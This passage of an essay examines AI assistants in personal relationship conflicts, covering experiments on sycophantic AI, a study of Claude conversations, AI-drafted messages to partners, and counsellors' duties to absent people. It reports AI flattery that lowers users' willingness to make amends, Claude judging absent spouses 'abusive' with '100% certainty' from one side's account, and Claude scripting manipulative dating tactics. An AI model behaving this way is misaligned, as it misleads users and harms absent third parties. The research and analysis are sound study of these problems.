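In the first of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. They then read an AI reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. The second experiment, with 801 people, was similar, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds chatting with an AI about a real conflict from their past.

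Participants then rated how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, some told a person replied | 43% higher | 21% lower |
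| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These figures compare people who got the approving AI with people who got the critical one. The 10% drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The live chat is more realistic, so its smaller effects are probably closer to what happens in everyday use.

The letters that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes may be better evidence of the effect on that person than the ratings, which that person would never see. Three-quarters of the people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with half of those who had read approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

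The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that the live chat used one model instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another instructed to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between a flattering model and a critical one. If a fair assistant's effect fell halfway between them, flattery would explain about half of the 10%.

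Nobody had judged who was right in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, either. Some participants may have been right, in which case it would not matter that they were less willing to apologise. This is less of a concern for the imagined disputes, where the Reddit verdict went against the participants.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more than the neutral one did, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. This counts against the idea that one flattering chat turns a user against her husband. It doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured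 what people thought of their own behaviour. Ana may think no worse of Ben and still become less willing to give way.

Repeated use may matter more. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either use no AI or discuss personal dilemmas with one of three AIs in 12 sessions over three weeks. People who used the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

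In another of their experiments, people who had just talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough. They also expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand. That person was someone they would go to for advice, not necessarily the person they had quarrelled with. But if the same thing happens with Ben, Ana may start their conversation feeling that she has already discussed the matter enough.

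### Verdicts on people who are absent

Experiments usually last minutes, but some people discuss the same relationship with an assistant for hundreds of messages. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings cover only the potential for distorted beliefs, moral judgements or actions, because a chat transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

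Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with under 1% in software development.

Other people were often the subject of these conversations. When there was a risk of false beliefs, they were most often beliefs about what someone else was thinking or feeling. When the AI gave moral verdicts, they were most often about people in the user's life. The researchers' summaries describe Claude calling partners and parents "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and telling users that they "don't owe them anything". Some users made decisions about cutting off contact on the basis of such verdicts. In conversations about affairs, Claude described spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affair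 as "choosing authenticity". (An AI wrote these summaries, and the phrases in them illustrate a pattern and may not be exact quotations.)

In one group of conversations about marriage, Claude told users it was "100% certain" of abuse or manipulation when it had only their accounts. Occasionally a user added context in the spouse's favour or expressed mixed feelings, and Claude typically treated this as a sign that the user was minimising the abuse. An assistant that responds this way can leave the user unable to say anything that would help the absent person. If Ana says that Ben drove her mother to hospital every week last winter, for example, the assistant might answer that controlling people often do favours.

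Some of these spouses probably were abusive. Like Claude, Sharma and colleagues saw only one side of each relationship, so they can't say how many of the verdicts were wrong. People who live with abuse often play it down, and an assistant that insisted there were two sides to everything could seriously harm them. The study can show that Claude expressed more certainty than one person's account could justify. Telling a wife "What you describe would be abusive" is safer than diagnosing her husband, and it still takes her seriously.

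In the most extreme romantic cases, users let Claude direct the relationship. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude supplied exact wording and emojis, told users to "wait 3-4 hours" before replying, estimated probabilities, and planned steps towards physical intimacy. Some of the tactics were manipulative. Users asked for "the script", sent it, and came back with the other person's reply. They wrote hardly any of the messages through which the other person was getting to know them.

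The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270 in the sample. These include the regretted messages to relatives and former partners. The true number must be higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. The study may also miss many people who set out to manipulate a partner, since its first filter removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

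Users' ratings suggest which problems they notice. Users gave far fewer approving ratings than average to conversations in which they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but more than average to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because a user who believes something false about her husband thinks she has learned something about him.

### Whether assistants are fairer than friends

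Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed preferred AI because their friends always took their side. The figures above don't contradict this, because Cheng and colleagues compared models mostly with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who had no friendship to protect. An assistant that flatters more than those people could still flatter less than Ana's best friend, who might have called Ben selfish before hearing the whole story.

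Some evidence also suggests that people don't accept whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

However, a user's feeling that the AI is fair is poor evidence that it is. In the live chat, participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering model as for the critical one. In the experiment where some people were told a human had written the reply, flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective.

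Suppose Ana thinks she and Ben are equally likely to be in the wrong, and the assistant would take her side 90% of the time if she were right (an invented figure) and 51% of the time if she were wrong (as in the Reddit test). Its agreement should then raise her confidence that she is right from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.51), or about 64%. If she mistakenly believes it would take her side only 10% of the time when she is wrong, her confidence will rise to 90%. She knows her best friend is biased and can allow for it, but she may not think to do the same with the assistant.

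Friends can also do things that assistants usually can't. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) points out that a friend may get tired of hearing about the same problem repeatedly, start to worry, or doubt the way you describe it. A friend who has had dinner with Ben can say that the behavior you describe doesn't sound like him. Some of Wan and Hwang's participants turned to AI because of this kind of impatience, though it may sometimes have been useful feedback.

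People seem able to recognise different styles when they can compare them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But most people have only one conversation about a quarrel, so they can't compare it with the one they would have had with a more critical assistant.

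### Whether flattery manipulates the user or misinforms them

If flattery only misinforms Ana, telling her that the assistant flatters people should help her give its opinion less weight. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,610 people. Everyone talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong.

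People who saw the warning trusted the AI less and thought it less objective. But they felt no less understood by it, and the warning had no detectable effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

One explanation is that flattery works mainly by making people feel understood, and that knowing it is flattery doesn't remove the feeling. This is consistent with research showing that flattery from humans can affect people even when they recognise it as insincere. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people noticed when AI replies became more flattering. In most situations, they stopped finding the replies warmer once the flattery became too obvious. In personal relationship conflicts, however, the most extreme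 flattery seemed warmer again.

This supports calling flattery manipulation, but there is another explanation that doesn't. A general warning doesn't tell users what the assistant left out. Ana could fully believe that the assistant is biased in her favour and still be misinformed, because she wouldn't know what a fair adviser would have said about Ben.

The accounts of manipulation also disagree about this case. If manipulation has to be hidden, the flattering AI may have manipulated the people who saw no warning but not those who did, although it influenced both groups about equally. The same difficulty came up with the car buyer who sees through the salesman's flattery. On the trickery account, someone has to be trying to lead the user astray. The researchers in these experiments met that condition by instructing the AI to flatter, but a developer whose assistant flatters people by accident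 does not.

Ordinary flattery comes closest to counting as manipulation on Klenk's indifference account, at least if the flattery comes from training for users' approval. It is less certain how much training encourages such flattery. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and used a preference model to choose the best. This didn't change the share of risky replies much. The preference model wasn't pushing Claude towards or away from such replies, which is roughly what indifference means.

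"Misinforms" is therefore the safer word for most of what happens when an assistant agrees too readily. "Manipulates" is fair when a developer knows that its assistant flatters users about their quarrels and leaves it that way because they keep coming back. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this incentive in a study where participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

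The difference also affects what Ben can do. If Ana is only misinformed, he can tell her most of what the assistant left out, provided she asks him before making up her mind. If she was persuaded because she finally felt understood, his reasons may not be enough, and he may have to show her that he understands her too.

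## Whether hiding the assistant's help deceives the third party

Ben may never find out that Ana asked an AI assistant how to talk to him. If she keeps it to herself, he could be wrong about three things:

- Authorship: he thinks she chose the words herself.
- Feeling: he thinks she feels what the message expresses.
- Strategy: he thinks she is just telling him what is on her mind, when she is following a plan.

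Each mistake can occur without the others. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian courts Roxane with letters that Cyrano writes for him. Roxane is wrong about who wrote the letters, but Christian does love her. (In Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), Lennart Ante calls AI's separation of author and sender the "Cyrano Effect".) A man who writes every word of an insincere apology himself misleads his wife only about how he feels. If Ana gets a plan from the assistant but uses her own words, Ben is wrong only about strategy.

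### Which mistakes are deception

Ana isn't lying if she doesn't mention the assistant's help. People seldom explain how they worked out what to say, and others rarely mind. Her silence is deceptive if she knows Ben will assume something false and keeps quiet because she wants him to believe it.

A user who sends her partner a message drafted with AI can be fairly sure he will assume she wrote it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you to a close friend or a job application. People who were told nothing about AI rated Alex about as favourably as people who knew Alex had written every word (0.43 and 0.39 on a standardised scale). The rating was −0.94 among people who knew a chatbot had written the whole email, and 0.13 among people told only that it might have. If this last group averaged the two ratings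 given under certainty, weighted by how likely they thought each case was, they put the chance of AI authorship at (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or a little under 20%. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

They ran this survey in November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since. A later article from the University of Michigan describes two experiments by the same pair, with more than 1,300 people (possibly including the first group), and still reports that most people don't consider that a personal message could be AI-generated. Daters seem warier, since Scientific American cites a 2025 study by the security company Norton in which six in ten dating-app users believed they had encountered at least one AI-written conversation. But those users only had to suspect one conversation among dozens with strangers, and Zhu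 and Molnar's participants thought their friends and relatives used AI for messages less than the general public did.

If Ana sends a message the assistant drafted because she wants credit for finding the words, she is deceiving Ben about authorship. If she only wanted the message to be clear, "deceiving" is too strong, but she is lying if he asks and she says she wrote it alone. Faking a feeling is deception with or without AI. Hiding a strategy is harder to judge, since nearly everyone plans a difficult conversation a little and Ben would probably not be surprised to learn that his wife did. She deceives him if she disguises the plan, for example by pretending that the subject of her mother came up by chance.

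Deceiving Ben manipulates him only if the false belief helps change what he thinks, feels or does. If Ana's reasons convince him, it doesn't matter that he wrongly credits her with a nice phrase about her mother's last good years. An apology is different, since he may forgive her partly because he pictures her struggling to write it. False beliefs about strategy are usually the most serious, because they concern the influence itself and can stop him from resisting it. Even then, unless all hidden influence is manipulation, whether Ben was manipulated depends partly on what the plan was. Waiting until he has slept is still fine, but a plan to mention his father whenever he wavers would be wrong even if he knew about it.

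### The covert triad

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, call this arrangement a covert triad. It looks like a relationship between two people, but an AI helps shape what one of them says, and only that person knows. Wang and Luppi take the idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that a third party changes a couple's relationship by making mediation, alliances and secrets possible.

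Their other concept, articulation labor, is the work of putting a feeling into words that a partner can take in. They distinguish it from feeling labor, the inner work of having the emotion, which nobody can do for someone else. One Reddit user knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. On this view, such a user delegates only the wording, and the remorse is still their own. But the two kinds of labor aren't always separate. Another user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they typed it out to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. If an assistant suggests "hurt" and the user accepts too quickly, both partners could be wrong about what the user feels.

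Wang and Luppi count an AI as a third party, forming a triad, when it interprets the partner, weighs up the situation and proposes what to say and why. An AI that fixes spelling or suggests synonyms is an instrument. The distinction is useful because it matches the mistake about strategy. Ben loses very little by not knowing that software corrected Ana's commas, but he loses more if it also explained his character to her without his knowledge.

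The comparison with friends is less convincing. Wang and Luppi say that when one partner confides in a friend, both partners can question that friend, unlike the AI. But Ben probably has no idea what Ana tells her sister. Wang and Luppi also quote Simmel's view that intimacy rests on what each person shows only to the other. Taken literally, that would make any honest talk with a sister a small betrayal. They identify the scale, speed and ease of concealment as new, but these are differences of degree.

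Their evidence is 131 public items from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 62 are accounts by people who used AI, 26 come from partners on the receiving end, 36 are journalism, commentary or advice, and 7 are satire or promotion. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they say the collection probably over-represents hidden and contested use. People who learned that a partner had used AI and didn't mind had little reason to post about it. The collection is useful for learning what people object to, but not for estimating how many do.

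Some people use AI openly with their partners. One couple who kept having the same argument about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. One partner found this helpful because neither of them had to be "the bad guy". But being open doesn't always help. In The Irish Times' *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a wife complains that "there's no longer just two of us in this relationship". Her husband says he now feels fully heard. She knows he uses the AI, but she feels judged by it and thinks he loves hearing that he is in the right.

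### Acts that only a partner can perform

In *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) argues that using AI can wrong a partner even when nobody hides it. In his example, Jamie is arguing by text with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written but express exactly what Jamie means, and the couple make up.

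Battisti considers three explanations of what is wrong with Jamie using ChatGPT to make up with Kia, and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have hidden the help, but Kia could still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about it. Jamie may have made little effort, but some people are good at making up and hardly have to try. Using ChatGPT might show a lack of commitment, but an insecure person might also use it because they care a great deal about getting it right.

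Battisti's own explanation is that couples have two kinds of obligation. Some only require an outcome, so a man who has promised to mow the lawn but is bad at it can pay a gardener. Others require the partner in person. If his partner's sister has died, he can't pay a psychologist to console her for him, even if the psychologist would do it much better. Battisti puts apologising and resolving a quarrel in this second group.

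To meet such an obligation, a person must act with what he calls second-person authenticity, which has two conditions. The person must perform the act themselves, including the thinking and emotion it requires, and the act must fit the character their partner has come to know. Jamie's messages fail the second condition if Jamie could never have written them. If ChatGPT learned to imitate Jamie from old messages, the new messages might meet the second condition but would still fail the first.

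This is why Kia might not be satisfied if Jamie confessed to the AI's help. She could know exactly how the apology came about and still feel that she hasn't had one from Jamie, so the wrong here is neither deception nor manipulation.

Battisti's argument depends on equating writing a message with going through the emotional process behind it, but a person can do either without the other. Someone might spend an evening rejecting an assistant's drafts because none of them admits what he did, while someone else types "sorry, my fault" in four seconds. Battisti would have to say that the second apology is more authentic, which is hard to believe. He also accepts that these obligations depend on what each couple can reasonably expect of each other, so his argument can't settle the matter for every couple.

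### Four messages

Battisti's argument is strongest for apologies. Ben wants to know whether Ana understands what she did, and he can't learn that from the message if the assistant identified the fault for her. But if she told the assistant what she had done and why it was wrong, and it only took out her excuses, she could tell him, if asked, exactly what she was sorry for.

Lovers have always borrowed words, and nobody thinks the sender of a card wrote the Shakespeare sonnet in it. But a love letter about Ben himself shows him that Ana has noticed things about him. The letter still shows this if she supplies the details and the assistant arranges them. If the assistant invents plausible details, Ben is wrong about what she noticed as well as who wrote the letter, and he has more reason to feel cheated than a clumsy letter would have given him.

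The argument is much weaker for a break-up text, because the sender is no longer trying to show that the bond is intact. The other person mostly needs to know that it is over and to get an honest answer about why. *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 21 people who had been through the end of a romance (12) or a close friendship (9) in the past three years. They were asked how AI might have helped, so their answers are largely hypothetical. Several wanted help with wording and tone, so that they could be direct without being harsh. Others wanted to find the words themselves, including one who said that the words she chooses as she writes are "the most honest words for me". Either approach seems acceptable. A worse risk than hiding the help is that an assistant, asked to be gentle, supplies a kind but false reason for leaving.

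Battisti allows grammar checks, and translation for couples who don't share a first language, but this exception is too narrow for people who struggle with words. A man who freezes whenever he has to discuss his feelings may need help with the order and the ideas as well as the spelling, and Battisti's first condition seems to rule that out. Wang and Luppi's distinction is fairer to him, because the feelings are his own and he needs help only to express them. His wife may overestimate how fluent he is, but she will probably find out when they talk in person.

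### How people judge AI-assisted messages

Early studies found that people think less of senders who use AI. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, before ChatGPT, people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they knew that AI had written the hosts' profiles. In 2023, Glikson and Asscher found that people considered an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was smaller when AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar, which supports Battisti's exceptions.

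A later paper, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), suggests a reason for these results. It reports two experiments with 399 people in total, who imagined getting a message from a friend, John, about a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. In the second experiment, participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

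| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blaming | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Only the differences for apologies and thanks were statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of what the sender is like, rather than evidence that the sender is cold. When they asked why John had used AI, half of the reasons people gave (73 of 145) were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 were about a lack of regard for the other person.

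The largest set of studies is Claessens, Veitch and Everett's *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with six experiments and 3,935 British participants. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that people judged AI use most harshly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Digital Watch's *Study warns against using AI for Valentine’s messages* adds that AI users seemed less caring and less trustworthy even when the writing was good and they had disclosed the help. Wang and Luppi cite a 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues on romantic messages, in which a brief disclosure only partly restored perceived effort and authenticity.

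Senders seem to share these misgivings. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour, told the Associated Press that everyone in her experiments felt guilty about using AI for personal messages, even those who had used it before (*Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?*, ABC News, 2026). She traces the guilt to dishonesty and says people "felt like they were manipulating". Their guilt shows how they see their own behaviour, but people can also feel guilty about breaking a convention that benefits no one.

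These results probably overstate what would happen between Ana and Ben. Khadpe's and Zhu's participants judged an imaginary person from a single message, and Alex had sent the chatbot's text unchanged. Ben has years of other evidence about whether Ana is warm. But no participant had to wonder which of their spouse's earlier messages were real, as Ben might.

### When partners find out

That doubt appears in several of the posts Wang and Luppi collected. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for every apology over several months. The most popular reply was that the lying "would be the dealbreaker". Another person felt "tricked and betrayed" after opening up about their feelings and then finding that the answers were AI-generated. But one woman who was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her said it led to some difficult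 conversations they needed to have, and she decided that it showed he cared.

Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people are discovering painful secrets in their partners' AI conversations. If Ben read Ana's, he would learn who wrote a message, but also that she had asked how to get him to agree, and perhaps that she had turned down the suggestion about his father.

Reading the chat could also mislead him in new ways. It may contain things Ana said only because she was angry, drafts she would never have sent, and the assistant's verdict that he is controlling, which she may not share. Unless she had agreed to it, he would also be reading something she had good reason to think was private.

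### The case against a general duty to disclose

Requiring people to always disclose AI help would prevent some deception, but one good objection is that the label can mislead too. In Khadpe's first experiment, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send John's message. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether he is warm or cold. His apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. If John was truly sorry, the label corrected a mistake about authorship but made people less likely to recognise a real feeling.

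Disclosing the AI's help can also spare senders blame they deserve. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if AI had been involved. If Ana sends Ben the line about his father and tells him that AI helped with the wording, he may blame her less for it, even though she chose to send it.

Defenders of AI messages often compare them to greeting cards, as one of Wang and Luppi's Reddit users does, but everyone knows that the sender of a card didn't write the verse. The comparison would be stronger if people assumed that most messages were written with AI help, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that they don't yet.

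Friends' advice is a better comparison. People rarely begin a difficult conversation by listing everyone they consulted. *What if I Use Help for This?*, by Wei, Kang and Liu, considers help from other people online alongside help from AI, since either can reduce the personal effort that a close relationship calls for. Battisti accepts the parallel. He sees nothing wrong with a friend, or ChatGPT, asking questions that help Jamie understand the quarrel. He thinks it is a problem if either one dictates the reply, though this happens less often with friends because they get tired or refuse. This seems right, and it means that Ana doesn't have to report every consultation with an assistant, just as she doesn't have to report every call to her sister.

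A general duty to disclose AI help would be hardest on the people who need that help most. Claessens and the artist Olivia Tai told the Associated Press that AI could be justified for couples without a shared native language or for people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. A wife probably already knows that her husband has dyslexia, but someone writing to a new match would have to reveal a disability or accept the penalty for disclosing AI help. Khadpe's participants also rated John as less competent when they saw the label (4.09 instead of 4.70).

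People also need privacy to think before they speak, and a woman working out how to leave a violent husband could be in danger if she had to tell him she had asked for advice. Ben has a claim to privacy too, over what Ana tells the assistant about him. One of Fu's interviewees said she would feel bad about pasting in a former partner's messages because "it's also their texts". A note at the bottom of Ana's message would come too late to protect Ben's privacy. It would be better for her to ask him first or leave his messages out.

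The most serious objection is that disclosing who wrote a message doesn't reveal the strategy behind it. Ana could truthfully tell Ben that AI had helped with her wording, and he still wouldn't know she had picked the sentence most likely to make him feel guilty. If she took only the plan from the assistant and said everything in her own words, there would be no AI-written text to label.

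## What counsellors owe to people who are discussed but absent

If Ana took her question to a human counsellor instead, the counsellor would still hear only her account of Ben's two refusals, and Ana might still come home with a plan. Counsellors have long worked this way, and have had to think about what they owe a husband they never meet. They owe him very little under their professional codes and more under some of their theories. But one well-tested treatment trains wives and parents to change the behaviour of someone who isn't in the room.

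### Who the client is

A counsellor owes most of her duties to the client, and people become clients by agreement. Ben doesn't become one just because Ana's sessions affect him. If he comes to one session to help her, he is a visitor. If they book together, they are both clients, although many couple therapists prefer to call the relationship their client.

Confusion about who the client is can hurt people. A husband may speak freely to his wife's therapist because he believes the therapist is there for both of them, then find out during the divorce that she wasn't. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* therefore includes a standard on therapy with couples and families. A psychologist who agrees to see several related people must make clear at the outset which of them are clients and what her relationship with each will be. The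 American Counseling Association (ACA) has a similar rule in its 2014 code. The British Psychological Society has long used "client" for any person, couple or family a psychologist deals with professionally. By that definition, Ben would be a client only if the psychologist dealt with him.

Family therapists have broader duties. In its 2015 code, the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy commits its members to the welfare of families as well as individuals, and to seeking a balance between conflicting goals within a family. It leaves decisions about marriage, separation and divorce to the clients. In the UK, Southern Trust's *Policies and Procedure for Family Therapists Working Within CAMHS* describes family therapy as work on patterns of interaction, which a therapist may do with "individuals, couples, families or parts of them". So a family therapist could see Ana alone and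 still regard the therapy as work on how Ana and Ben interact.

### What the codes require towards everyone else

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the largest professional body for counsellors in the UK, brought in new rules in November 2026. BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) requires members to do no harm "to people using our services" and to put those people's needs first. Family and friends come under "external factors", meaning things outside the counselling relationship that may affect it or be affected by decisions made in it. Members must consider these factors when they explain an ethical decision. In one passage, BACP also asks members to make decisions, as far as possible, together with the people affected. Read literally, that would include Ben, but BACP's examples of such people are clients, supervisees, trainees,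 organisations and research participants.

Ben gets some indirect protection. The glossary to BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026* (2026) counts damage to existing relationships as a form of harm, so a counsellor who needlessly turned Ana against her husband would have harmed Ana. This protects Ben only when his interests match Ana's. If Ana tricked him into agreeing and was happier for it, he would have no grounds under this definition to complain about the counsellor who had helped her.

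BACP's rules on AI have the same gap. Members need a client's informed consent before putting that client's personal data into an AI tool, but they don't need consent from other people described in the notes, such as a husband whose drinking and temper take up half of them. Data protection law may give him some rights of his own.

American counsellors are in much the same position. In NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), Lynn Linde, the ACA's chief of professional practice, describes the code as a guide to counsellors' responsibilities towards clients, students, supervisees, research participants and consultees, but does not mention clients' relatives. The ACA planned to submit a shorter code to its governing board in fall 2026, with separate guidelines on fast-changing subjects such as AI. Linde said the core values would not change.

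American psychologists have the most generous wording. Under one of their general principles, they should try to safeguard the welfare and rights of "other affected persons" as well as the people they work with, but the general principles are aspirational and unenforceable. A narrower standard, which their association can enforce, may protect Ben better. Psychologists may normally give an opinion of someone's psychological characteristics only after examining that person. If they can't, they must explain how the lack of information affects their opinion and limit their conclusions accordingly. This standard would not allow a psychologist to call Ben a narcissist based on three paragraphs from Ana, as an AI assistant might.

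Danger is the main exception to putting the client first. In 1969 a patient of a University of California clinic killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he meant to. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other states have since adopted some version of this duty. BACP expects members to share information, in line with their legal obligations, when they believe someone is at immediate risk of serious harm. These duties don't protect Ben, because Ana threatens him only with guilt and pressure from her mother.

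### Triangulation

When Ana turns to a counsellor, her sister or an assistant because things are tense with Ben, family therapists call it triangulation. Murray Bowen, the American psychiatrist who made triangles central to his theory of families, thought that two people under strain will almost always pull in a third. This lowers the tension for a while, which can be useful, but it can also leave the original problem unresolved.

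Faith Drew, a family therapist in Arizona, applies the idea of triangulation to chatbots in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*. She sees value in it, whether the third party is a friend or a bot. It goes wrong, she says, when one person gets answers alone and nothing forces them to come back and deal with the other person. She also thinks the outcome depends on the question asked, and recommends "What is my role in the conflict?"

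The reporter who interviewed her had been trying ChatGPT as a couples' counsellor, with her boyfriend David's agreement. She recorded one of their quarrels and uploaded the transcript. ChatGPT suggested that she was carrying most of the emotional labour. When she pushed for more balance, it still credited her with "clear communication", which David wanted explained. Then she gave it a message from him and asked what was missing on her end. She found that answer accurate. David had lately been cooking for her when she worked late and putting aside his own work to talk. One journalist's experiment with one couple proves little, but Drew's advice did seem to work. Unlike Ben, David was also present and could object.

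### Taking the side of someone who isn't there

Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy, a Hungarian-American psychiatrist and a founder of family therapy, thought therapists owed much more to absent people than the codes now require. He held that a therapist is accountable to everyone the therapy may affect, including relatives who never attend and children not yet born. In his method, which he called multidirected partiality, the therapist takes each person's side in turn rather than staying neutral. She gives each of them credit for what they have contributed and suffered, and expects her clients to learn to do the same.

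When Ana is alone in the room, the therapist does this mostly by asking questions. She might ask what Ben already does for Ana's mother, what he would lose if she moved in, and how he would describe the past year if he were there. She can ask these questions and still sympathise with Ana, whose worry is real. An assistant could easily ask them too. In the experiments on sycophancy, the flattering AI replies tended to leave out the other person's point of view.

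The therapist has to work out Ben's side from what Ana tells her. If Ana doesn't know why he refused, or has forgotten, the therapist can only guess, and a confident guess in Ben's favour may be as wrong as one against him. Her best option then is to send Ana back to ask him.

Abuse raises a harder problem. A woman who has finally told someone that her husband hits her doesn't need to hear about his difficult childhood. Boszormenyi-Nagy's defenders can answer that partiality includes holding people to account, and that a therapist can recognise what a man has been through while being clear that it doesn't excuse him. That is a fair account of what the theory permits, but in practice it depends heavily on timing and tone, and a therapist who gets those wrong may lose the client.

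### Therapists who undermine marriages

William Doherty, a family therapist at the University of Minnesota, accuses his own profession of harming absent spouses without noticing. He argues that therapists who see one partner alone undermine marriages by treating ordinary unhappiness as pathology, siding with whichever spouse is leaning towards leaving, and excusing themselves with slogans about not being there to save marriages.

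He includes himself, recalling in Psychotherapy Networker's *Couples on the Brink* a 35-year-old named Mary Ann, with two small children, who came to him in the 1970s to decide whether to end an unhappy marriage. As a young therapist, he had learned to treat such decisions with what he now calls "pseudo-objectivity". *Keeping or Ending Commitments* sets out his later view that a committed relationship has an ethical side that merely being in a relationship does not, and that therapists have barely begun to take this seriously. He applies this view to adults' relationships with their parents as well as to marriage.

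Doherty and Harris (2022), in *Relationship‐undermining statements by psychotherapists*, surveyed 101 people who had gone to individual therapy with relationship problems. They asked whether the therapist had suggested that the partner would never change, had bad motives or had a diagnosable disorder, that the relationship was beyond repair, or that leaving was the best option. Such statements were common, and clients who had heard more of them reported worse outcomes for the relationship and an earlier end to therapy.

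This is weak evidence of harm because the sample was small and not random, and the clients were reporting from memory. The causation could also run the other way, since therapists have more reason to say that a marriage is finished when it is. Still, the questions would make a good test for an assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude made several of the same judgements about spouses it knew only from the user's account.

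The standard reply to Doherty is that a therapist's loyalty belongs to her client. In BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions* (2018), the version that the 2026 rules replaced, members promised to put clients first by "making clients our primary concern". There are good reasons for this. People tell a counsellor things they have told nobody else, and they would stop if they thought she was weighing their interests against their partner's. Someone who has spent years accommodating a domineering partner may never have had anyone entirely on their side. The counsellor is also poorly placed to represent a partner she has never met.

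The reply is right about whose interests the therapist should serve, but it doesn't justify most of what Doherty complains about. Telling Mary Ann that her husband will never change doesn't serve her interests if it is a guess, because she will rely on it when she makes a decision about her children's home. Doherty, too, accepts that some marriages can't last. The two sides really disagree only where the client would be better off at the absent person's expense. The usual example is a client who would be happier leaving a dull but decent husband. A therapist who puts the client first will help her leave, while Doherty would want her to think about what she promised her husband.

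Both sides assume that the client is making a decision about her own life. But Ana wants to change Ben's mind, and most of this literature has little advice for a therapist whose client asks how to do that.

### Coaching a relative to change a drinker

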